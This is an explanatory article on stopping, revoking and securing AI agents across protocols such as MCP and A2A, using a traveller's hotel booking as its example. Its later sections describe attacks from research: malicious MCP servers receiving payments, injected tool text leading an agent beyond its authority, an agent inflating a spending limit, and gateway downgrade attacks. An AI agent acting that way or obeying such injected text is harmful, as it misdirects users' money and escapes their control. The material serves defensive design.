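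MCP has two ways to cancel, and the agent's software has to use the right one. For an ordinary call over a network, it closes the connection carrying the response. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the server must treat this as a cancellation and should then stop work. A dropped connection therefore looks the same to the server as a deliberate cancellation. Since July 2026, the software also can't resume a broken response stream. If the hotel agent loses its connection during the €420 charge, it can't determine from the response whether the payment went through, and retrying without checking could charge the traveller twice.

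The server can also turn a call into a long-running task. Once it has returned a task number, closing the connection no longer cancels anything, and the software has to send a separate command. In simplified form, the hotel agent's attempt to stop a payment could look like this:

```
tasks/cancel  pay-77   ->  resultType: complete
tasks/get     pay-77   ->  status: working
tasks/get     pay-77   ->  status: completed, paid 420 EUR
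```

The "complete" in the first reply means only that the server has received the request. The server must acknowledge a cancellation but doesn't have to stop the work. Vaswani (2026) notes in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* that in the experimental version of November 2025, the server answered a cancellation with the task's state. The newer method doesn't keep the client waiting, but it also lets the client delete its own record of a task as soon as it has asked for cancellation. This is fine if the task is fetching a weather report, but a bad idea if it is making a payment.

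The July revision also removed the command for listing tasks, because without sessions a server couldn't safely limit the list to the requesting client's tasks. An assistant that loses its task IDs therefore can't find out which tasks are still running on an MCP server, or cancel them. A2A kept its list command and requires agents to show each authenticated client only the tasks it is allowed to see. MCP servers that require a login could probably do the same.

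Now suppose that the hotel agent has also hired a taxi company's agent to drive the traveller from the airport to the hotel. At 14:10 the traveller cancels the hotel and keeps the flight:

1. The assistant cancels task hotel-42 and leaves the flight task alone.
2. The hotel agent stops work and marks its task as cancelled.
3. The payment company charged the card at 14:09, so the traveller needs a refund.
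4. The taxi agent hears nothing. The assistant doesn't know that it exists, and A2A doesn't require the hotel agent to pass the cancellation on.

The assistant sees "cancelled" and may report that everything is settled, while a driver still turns up at the airport on 4 May. A2A could reduce this problem by requiring an agent to forward a cancellation to everyone it has hired for the task and to report who hasn't confirmed. That would still fail if the hotel agent had crashed, since nobody else knows about the taxi. Pamela Dingle similarly remarked at the IETF session in Vienna that starting a session is easy and revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available.

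### How browsers learned to revoke certificates

A website's certificate can become dangerous before it expires, for example if someone steals the site's private key. The certificate authority can revoke the certificate, but the certificate itself doesn't change, so each browser has to get the revocation status some other way.

The oldest method is a revocation list. Each authority publishes the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked, and the browser downloads the list. Mozilla's *CRLite* counts about 3,000 such lists totaling 300 MB, and no browser downloads all of them every day.

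In an online status check, the browser uses a protocol called OCSP to ask the authority about one certificate at a time. This avoids the large download but delays the page. In Firefox, the checks delayed new connections by a median of 100 milliseconds. They also let the authority see which website the user was about to visit, and others on the network could usually see it too because most checks were unencrypted.

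The worst problem with online checks was what to do when no answer came. If browsers had refused the certificate, a failure at one authority would have made all of its customers' websites unreachable. Hotel and airport networks often block outside traffic, including the status check for the login page itself, until the guest has logged in. Most browsers therefore gave up after a short wait and accepted the certificate, a policy called soft-fail. In 2012 the Google engineer Adam Langley compared soft-fail to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, because a criminal who wants to use a stolen key usually has to intercept the victim's traffic, and can then block the status check too.

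Browser makers then began collecting revocations themselves and sending them to users. Chrome's list contains about 35,000 of roughly four million revocations, or 1%. Firefox's CRLite, which Mozilla turned on for desktop users in 2025, covers all revoked certificates in the public certificate logs. It compresses them into about 300 kB of downloads a day, half the size of Chrome's list, and updates every 12 hours. As the share of checks that used CRLite rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

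Chrome's short list may be reasonable, because Chrome picks the entries by hand and a few revocations matter far more than the rest. Mozilla replies that nobody can reliably pick out the ones that matter. About half of all revocations come without a stated reason, and some of those probably involve a stolen key that the owner didn't want to disclose.

CRLite arrived just as online checks were disappearing. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, had announced that it would stop answering them. *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking* (Ristić, 2025) suggests that this deadline may have pushed Mozilla to finish CRLite.

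### Letting certificates expire sooner

Even a perfect list helps only if the authority revokes the certificate. The rules require revocation within 24 hours in some cases, but the CA/Browser Forum concedes that it doesn't consistently happen on time. Expiry is much more dependable, because the browser only has to compare a date with its own clock. In 2025 the Forum's members therefore agreed to shorten certificates in steps, which Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, sets out:

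| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime | Average time left if a key leaks at a random moment |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

The last column is simply half of the lifetime, and assumes that owners use each certificate until it expires.

The 200-day limit is now in force. In July 2026 certificate authorities and browser makers voted unanimously to remove leftover references to 398 days from the rules for one type of certificate (CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026)). Some authorities are moving early. DigiCert's limit has been 199 days since February 2026 and will be 99 days from 1 March 2027 (DigiCert's *TLS SSL certificate validity*). Let's Encrypt still issues 90-day certificates by default but will reduce its maximum to 45 days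 by February 2028, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* (2026). It already offers six-day certificates to anyone who asks.

The Forum is also shortening how long an authority may rely on an old check that the applicant controls the domain, from 398 days to 10. Let's Encrypt will cut its own limit further, from 30 days to 7 hours, according to *From 90 to 45*, a post by ISRG, the non-profit that runs it. Without fresh checks, someone who had lost the domain could keep renewing short certificates for months, and agents' tokens have the same weakness.

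### Revoking an agent's token

OAuth has had a standard way to revoke tokens since 2013. The assistant sends its token to the authorisation server, which confirms that it issued the token to this client and then cancels it. But many tokens carry a signature and an expiry time so that the payment company's server can check them without contacting any other server. A payment server that checks tokens this way will accept a revoked one until it expires. A later extension lets the payment server check with the authorisation server whether a token is still active. The result is accurate, but the extra request brings back the delay, the loss of privacy and the question of what to do when the authorisation server doesn't respond.

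Delegation makes revocation harder. When the assistant exchanges its €900 token for a €450 token that the hotel agent will use, the token exchange standard doesn't link the two. Revoking the assistant's token may leave the hotel agent's token working, unless the company running the authorisation server has chosen to link them.

It also helps if the agent has its own identity. The proposed charter in IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026) gives this as a reason to separate an agent's identity from its user's. If the assistant logs in as the traveller, the payment company can't lock out the assistant without locking out the traveller.

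With security-event signals, the company that revokes a token tells the others instead of waiting for them to ask. The OpenID Foundation finished its Shared Signals Framework for this in 2025. The payment company subscribes to events from the assistant's login provider, and when the traveller ends the assistant's access, the provider sends a signed message. Simplified, it might contain:

```
{ "issuer":  "login.assistant.example",
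  "event":   "session-revoked",
  "subject": "trip-assistant-1868",
  "time":    "14:10" }
```

The payment company checks the signature and stops accepting the assistant's tokens. Microsoft's cloud login service uses a similar method. Its tokens can last up to 28 hours where the receiving service supports revocation signals, because a revocation normally reaches that service within about 15 minutes.

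Signals work best between companies that already know each other, because someone has to set up the subscription. The taxi company that the hotel agent hired ten minutes ago probably has none. If a signal is lost, the receiver keeps accepting the token, as with soft-fail. Signals are useful for speeding up a stop, but tokens still need a short expiry in case a signal doesn't arrive.

### How long a stopped agent can keep acting

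The exposure window is the time between an order to stop and the moment when the last credential stops working. Suppose that authority passes down three hops, from the traveller to the assistant, then to the hotel agent and finally to the taxi agent. Each agent gets its own 60-minute token, and the services that accept the tokens check only the signature and the expiry time. In the worst case, it goes like this:

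1. The assistant receives its token at 12:00. The traveller revokes the assistant's access a moment later.
2. Just before 13:00, the hotel company's authorisation server accepts the assistant's unexpired token and issues the hotel agent a new one. It hasn't heard about the revocation.
3. Just before 14:00, the taxi company's server does the same for the taxi agent, whose token works until almost 15:00.

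The window is close to three hours, although no token lasts more than one hour. With n hops and a token lifetime of L, the window can reach n × L. If the agents can also renew their own tokens without a new check, the window has no limit.

A renewal check removes the extra hours. Before any server issues or renews a token, it asks whether the traveller's original permission still stands. No new tokens appear after 12:00, so the last existing one expires by 13:00 and the window is at most L. Five-minute tokens reduce it further, but they also create more work. The table assumes a million trips in progress, with three agents each:

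| Arrangement | Longest window without renewal checks | Longest window with renewal checks | Requests for tokens or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens | 180 minutes | 60 minutes | 833 a second |
| 5-minute tokens | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 10,000 a second |
| Online check before every action, with one action per agent every 10 seconds | Not applicable | Almost none | 300,000 a second |

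Adding renewal checks to 60-minute tokens is the better first step because it cuts two hours from the worst case without requiring more tokens, though each server has to contact whoever holds the original permission. Moving to five-minute tokens after that requires twelve times as many requests. A large login provider could handle 10,000 a second, but a small hotel company that runs its own server would notice the increase.

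Five minutes is still a long time for software. An agent that deletes ten files a second would delete 3,000 before a five-minute token expired, and 36,000 before a one-hour token did. Actions like that need a rate limit or a check each time, while a five-minute token is enough for an agent that looks up train times.

A browser-style list could replace many of the online checks. If the authorisation server revoked 0.1% of the three million tokens, the list would have 3,000 entries and, at 16 bytes each, take up 48 kB. A payment company could download it every minute. The list stays small because the server can delete an entry as soon as its token expires, whereas a certificate list may have to keep an entry for months.

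### When the stop service doesn't answer

Online checks and short-lived tokens fail differently. If a payment server accepts tokens when it can't reach the status service, a criminal can keep using a stolen token by blocking that service. An agent that can't renew a short-lived token loses access when the token expires, so blocking the renewal service only makes the agent stop sooner.

That is safer for the traveller's money, but it makes every failure of the authorisation server more disruptive. Suppose the server is down for ten minutes and agents renew their tokens only when they expire. About a sixth of agents with 60-minute tokens lose access during the failure, compared with all agents with five-minute tokens. Agents with 60-minute tokens can also renew them half an hour early and keep access throughout the failure, which isn't possible with five-minute tokens.

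The right default when a service can't confirm that a token is valid depends on the action. A payment company should refuse a €420 charge, because the hotel agent can try again later. A calendar service could reasonably keep answering read requests for a few more minutes. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can also do harm. An agent that has cancelled an old flight but not yet booked the new one should be allowed to finish or undo that step, and the services involved need to agree beforehand which steps qualify. The choice was easier for browsers because a page that fails to load rarely leaves anything half done.

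### Who may use the switch

The traveller should be able to withdraw any permission they gave, including any the assistant has passed on. In OAuth, the client that holds the token sends the revocation request, so the traveller also needs a revocation page at the payment company that works when the assistant doesn't. The hotel company can stop its own agent, and the payment company can refuse any charge it considers fraudulent, so neither they nor the traveller need the power to stop every agent.

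A central service with that power would be attractive in an emergency, such as a flaw that affects a million agents at once. It would also be an obvious target for criminals. One who stole its signing key could stop all of an airline's agents and demand a ransom, and with five-minute tokens, flooding the service with traffic might be enough to stop them. The people who lawfully control the service could also misuse it, for example by shutting out a competitor's agents just before a big sale. A government could order them to stop the agents that a newspaper relies on.

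Each browser maker decides for itself which certificate authorities to block, so the web has no single switch of this kind. Several independent switches are slower than one and can leave gaps, as the eMudhra case showed, but a mistake or theft at one company does less damage.

The approval a stop needs could depend on how many agents it affects. One employee might be able to stop one agent immediately, while a stop for more than 10,000 might need two people and a signature from a second key. The second approval could delay the stop by several minutes in an emergency, so companies would have to practise it. Every stop should also send the agent's owner the name of whoever ordered it, the reason and a way to object. MCP's ordinary cancellation notice has an optional field for a reason, but judging by Mozilla's figures, people will probably often leave it empty.

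Restarting needs stricter rules than stopping. If the same message that stopped an agent could also restart it, a thief with the key could undo the stop. It is safer to keep a revoked token revoked and require the traveller to approve a new one.

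## Is one shared protocol safer than several?

One shared protocol is probably safer than several, as long as its safety features are mandatory and more than one group writes the software for it. If the features are optional, much of the advantage disappears. The best argument for having several protocols is that a flaw in a shared one can expose everyone at once.

### Four outcomes for the trip to Lisbon

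In the table, "mandatory" means that software refuses a request without the feature, not just that the specification contains the word "must".

| Outcome | Authorisation scoping | Provenance | Kill switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One protocol, mandatory safety features | Strong, because every payment company reads the same limit field | Strong, because every agent signs in one format and a missing signature stops the request | Good, because every agent has to pass a cancellation on, though it can't undo a finished payment |
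| One protocol, optional safety features | Uneven, because a limit works only if both sides support it | Patchy, because one agent that doesn't sign breaks the chain | Uneven, because the traveller may find out too late that an agent can't cancel |
| Several protocols joined by gateways | Weak at each gateway, because the next protocol may have no field for the limit | Weak, because translation invalidates the original signature | Slow, because a stop has to cross every gateway and one that fails blocks it |
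| Separate closed platforms | Strong inside a platform, because one company controls both ends, but absent outside it | Complete inside, but only the company can check its own log | Fast inside, because one company can cut off every agent, but useless outside |

MCP and A2A are currently closest to the second row. Closed platforms make agents easier to control. If one company runs the assistant, the hotel agent and the payment tool, it can enforce the €450 limit in its own database and stop all three within seconds. But the traveller has to trust that company completely, and these controls don't help if Hotel Aurora isn't on the platform.

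### One place to fix faults

In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for attacks on A2A that work even if everyone follows the specification and turns on every optional safeguard. They used language models to turn the specification into 929 formal statements and a map of the states a conversation can be in, then searched the map for attacks. Experts rejected about a quarter of the candidate attacks, leaving 11 vulnerabilities.

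One of them concerns the context number that can link the hotel booking to the flight. A2A doesn't specify who owns this number. If another customer of the hotel agent learned it, they could start a task in the traveller's context and get answers based on the traveller's earlier messages. The researchers propose tying each number to the client that created it. They reported the problem to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on the specification. One new rule in the specification would apply to every hotel agent, but each operator would still have to update its software.

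Faults between protocols are harder to report. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled five protocols and eight ways of connecting them. They checked 43 security requirements at the connections and found that 30 could fail. In the model that joins MCP to A2A, malicious text from an MCP tool passes through a bridge and leads an A2A agent to act beyond its authority. Neither protocol keeps a complete record, because the bridge is outside both. The researchers found no protocol that makes anyone responsible for securing such a bridge.

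Their figures also show how little a common protocol achieves by itself:

| Connection | Requirements that could fail |
|---|---|
| MCP to MCP | 5 of 7 |
| A2A to A2A | 2 of 4 |
| MCP to A2A | 7 of 9 |
| Five other mixed pairs | 16 of 23 |

Connections within one protocol failed 7 of 11 checks (64%), and mixed connections failed 23 of 32 (72%). With so few checks, that difference means little. The checks also show only that a failure is possible in a model, not how often it happens, and the researchers did not test the MCP-to-A2A failures on a working bridge. Using a single protocol therefore doesn't make chaining agents safe, but it does make somebody responsible for fixing failures in the chain.

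A single shared protocol also simplifies testing and enforcement. One test suite can check every product, and a payment network can require one format for spending limits instead of interpreting four.

### One flaw reaches everyone

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Daniel Geer and six other security specialists warned that a single attack could disable most of the world's personal computers, because nearly all of them ran Microsoft Windows. They compared this to a monoculture, a field planted with one crop that a single disease can destroy. The trade association that published the report represented Microsoft's competitors, which gave critics a reason to distrust the report but doesn't refute its argument.

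Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider gave a more substantial reply in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). Many attacks exploit badly configured computers, and administrators can configure one system more reliably than five. Software can also create variety automatically, for example by arranging a program's memory differently on each computer, so an attack that works on one computer fails on another.

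A simple calculation supports parts of both arguments. Suppose each protocol has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in a given year, independently of the others. If everyone uses one protocol, there is a 10% chance that everyone is exposed. If users are split equally among four protocols, the expected share of exposed users is still 10%, but the chance that everyone is exposed falls to 0.01%. However, using several protocols increases the risk for a traveller whose booking passes through three agents on three different protocols. An attacker needs a flaw in only one of them, so the traveller's risk rises from 10% to about 27% (1 − 0.9^3).

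The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 shows why it helps to have several implementations of one protocol. The flaw was a bug in OpenSSL, free software that many websites used for HTTPS. An optional feature called the heartbeat let one side check that the other was still there by sending a short text, stating its length, and asking for it back. OpenSSL didn't check that the stated length matched the text, so an attacker could send one byte, state a length of 64,000, and receive about 64 kB from the server's memory, which might include passwords or the website's private key. A team led by Zakir Durumeric estimated that 24–55% of popular HTTPS websites were initially vulnerable, though few of them had any use for the heartbeat.

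Heartbleed did not affect websites that ran other software for the same encryption protocol, so it is a better argument for several independent implementations of one protocol than for several protocols. MCP has less of this variety than it could, because so many products depend on its official development kits. But independent implementations don't help when the specification itself is at fault. For example, two hotel agents with no code in common can both have A2A's context problem.

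A shared protocol may also help attacks spread. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a benchmark of 847 scenarios in which attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time when agents reached their tools through MCP and 26.4% when they used other connections. The gap was widest for attacks that moved from one server to another, at 61.3% against 19.7%. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The gap for attacks between servers is still a reason for caution, because MCP makes it easy to connect many servers to one agent.

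Finally, with one shared protocol, everyone has to accept one group's choices. A company that disagrees with MCP's two lead maintainers has no other widely used tool protocol to switch to.

### How the protocols compare on security

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP, A2A, ANP and Agora, which lets agents negotiate their own message formats. The team, from the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, listed twelve weaknesses that can arise when an agent joins a network, while it operates, or when someone updates it. For each protocol, they scored the likelihood and impact of each weakness from 1 to 3, multiplied the two, and counted a result of 6 or 9 as high risk.

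No protocol scored as low-risk throughout. MCP and Agora generally scored worst, and A2A was in between. ANP scored best when agents join, because it ties each agent's identity to a cryptographic key. The scores are the researchers' own judgements of the designs, not counts of real attacks, and they predate A2A's first stable version and MCP's July revision.

The team also ran an experiment on MCP. They connected an agent's software to a genuine payment server and a malicious one, both with a tool called "payments.authorize_transaction", and asked it to make a payment through the genuine one 100 times in each condition:

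| How the software chose between the tools | Payments sent to the attacker |
|---|---|
| First on the list, genuine server first | 0 of 100 |
| First on the list, attacker first | 100 of 100 |
| Best description, attacker's sounded more trustworthy | 100 of 100 |
| Random choice between identical descriptions | 52 of 100 |

The last result is about what a coin toss would give. The experiment shows that an agent can pay the wrong server even when both servers use MCP correctly, because MCP doesn't tie a tool's name to its provider. It doesn't measure how often commercial products make this mistake, because the researchers wrote the selection rules themselves.

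*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025), an earlier comparison, is more informative about optional features. It simulated IBM's Agent Communication Protocol with its optional signatures only partly enforced, and altered and repeated messages got through. In CORAL, a protocol that adds blockchain payments, the server accepts a message only if it belongs to a verified connection, and it rejected every altered or repeated message in 50 trials. But the same server let an attacker connect with the wrong key in all 50 trials, so a protocol with one built-in safeguard may still lack others.

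These studies offer some support for competition between protocols. Apart from basic checks on message formats and sessions, ANP's identity check was the only security control that Zheng and colleagues found both assigned to someone and enforced in software. If the whole industry had settled on MCP's first version, which had no authentication, fewer people might have tried an identity check like ANP's.

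### How a spending limit disappears at a gateway

Gateways between protocols already exist. *InterSAGE* (2026) gives the example of IBM's ContextForge, which connects MCP, A2A and ordinary web services. Suppose that the assistant uses a protocol with signed spending limits, while the hotel accepts only a simple MCP call:

```
The assistant sends:
{ "request": "double room, 4 to 7 May",
  "max_amount": 450, "currency": "EUR",
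  "signature": "(covers everything above)" }

The gateway sends:
{ "method": "tools/call",
  "name": "book_room",
  "arguments": { "room": "double", "from": "4 May", "to": "7 May" } }
```

The hotel's tool has no field for a maximum price, so the gateway leaves out the limit. The only double room left costs €520, and the hotel's software books it without an error. The charge goes through unless the payment company has its own copy of the limit.

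The original signature is lost too, because it doesn't match the rewritten message. The gateway could add its own signature, but that would prove only what the gateway sent. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, found no existing method that carries an agent's identity across MCP, A2A and ordinary web requests. This gap is real, though the survey also serves to justify the paper's own solution.

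*OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network of agents, has sensible rules for such conversions. The gateway keeps the original fields and a hash of them, moves anything without an equivalent into an extension or a reference, and reports what it lost. In this case the assistant would learn that the limit had not reached the hotel and could withdraw the request before paying. Under the rules, a successful conversion should not be taken as evidence that the other side is trustworthy.

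The limit also has to be protected from changes by the gateway. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests attacks on a chain of four A2A participants that process a medical claim. The software's checks rejected 14 of 15 attacks. They missed one in which an agent added a permission while passing the task on, because they covered who was in the chain but not whether their authority had grown.

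In a separate test, the hospital's agent in the middle of the chain raised a limit from €120 to €9,000, and the insurer's agent accepted the new limit. This was possible because the agents protected the limit with a shared secret key, which lets anyone who can check a limit also forge one. If the patient's agent had digitally signed the limit, the hospital's agent could have checked it but not forged a new one.

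### Forcing a connection down to a weaker option

In a downgrade attack, the attacker makes two parties use a weaker option than the best one they both support. In October 2014, Google researchers published POODLE, an attack on an 18-year-old version of web encryption called SSL 3.0. Hardly anyone still needed SSL 3.0, but browsers tried it whenever newer versions failed. Someone who controlled a café's network could block attempts to use newer versions until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, then recover the cookie that kept the user logged in.

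A dishonest gateway could do something similar to the traveller:

1. The assistant asks the hotel agent which safety features it supports.
2. The hotel agent lists signed spending limits, but the gateway deletes them from the reply.
3. The assistant takes the hotel agent for an old version and sends a basic request without a limit.
4. The gateway books a €700 suite that earns it a commission.

Encryption between the assistant and the gateway doesn't help, because the gateway is one end of the connection. The hotel agent could sign its list of features, so the assistant would notice the deletion. The assistant could also remember that the hotel agent supported limits last week, or refuse to make any payment without a limit. Anbiaee and colleagues recommend tying identities and permissions to a particular protocol, so an attacker can't reuse them in a weaker one.

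Each additional protocol or old version gives attackers another target. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) reports that a draft submitted to the IETF calls attacks that move between protocols "protocol pivoting" and warns that defences designed for each protocol separately don't stop them.

### A small mandatory core

A compromise is to make a few safety features mandatory everywhere and let companies compete on the rest. Anbiaee and colleagues suggest a minimal shared description of identity, capabilities and provenance. For the trip, the shared core would also need a spending limit and cancellations that agents pass on to each other. Companies could still compete on how they find hotels, compare prices or describe rooms.

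Without such a core, companies that share a protocol may each add their own safeguards. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied 18 agent protocols and found that most standardise how messages travel and are formatted, but leave developers to use prompts and private code to check what the messages mean. Two hotels using the same protocol could therefore treat "€450 at most" differently.

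The core's features need to be mandatory because people rarely turn on optional ones, as DMARC's little-used reject policy showed. Mandatory features may drive some developers to a less demanding rival, but they can still protect more people than optional ones. Suppose that 150 of a protocol's 1,000 developers turn on an optional spending limit. If the limit becomes mandatory and 300 developers leave, the remaining 700 all have it, so the rule protects more people as long as fewer than 850 leave. But each departure can make the protocol less useful to the developers who remain, which can lead more of them to leave.

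TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the web's encryption protocol, dropped a method that let data-centre operators decrypt recorded traffic with a server's long-term key. Banks had asked the IETF to keep it. The European standards body ETSI then published a variant that allowed this decryption again, but the open web adopted TLS 1.3 anyway. TLS 1.3 had the support of the main browser makers, which a new agent protocol might lack.

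Mandatory checks should add little computing time. In the medical-claim experiment, all the checks together took a median of about 5 milliseconds, excluding network time. Managing keys is a greater burden, especially for small developers, and Donno and colleagues left it out of their study.

Writing "must" in a specification is also not enough. MCP requires servers to clean up the output of their tools, but when Zheng and colleagues sent five malicious texts through its official kit, all five came out unchanged. The core should therefore contain only rules that software can test, such as whether a payment exceeds its limit. It could also apply only to actions that spend money, delete data or reveal private information. A student who publishes a weather tool would then have no keys to manage and little reason to switch to a rival protocol.
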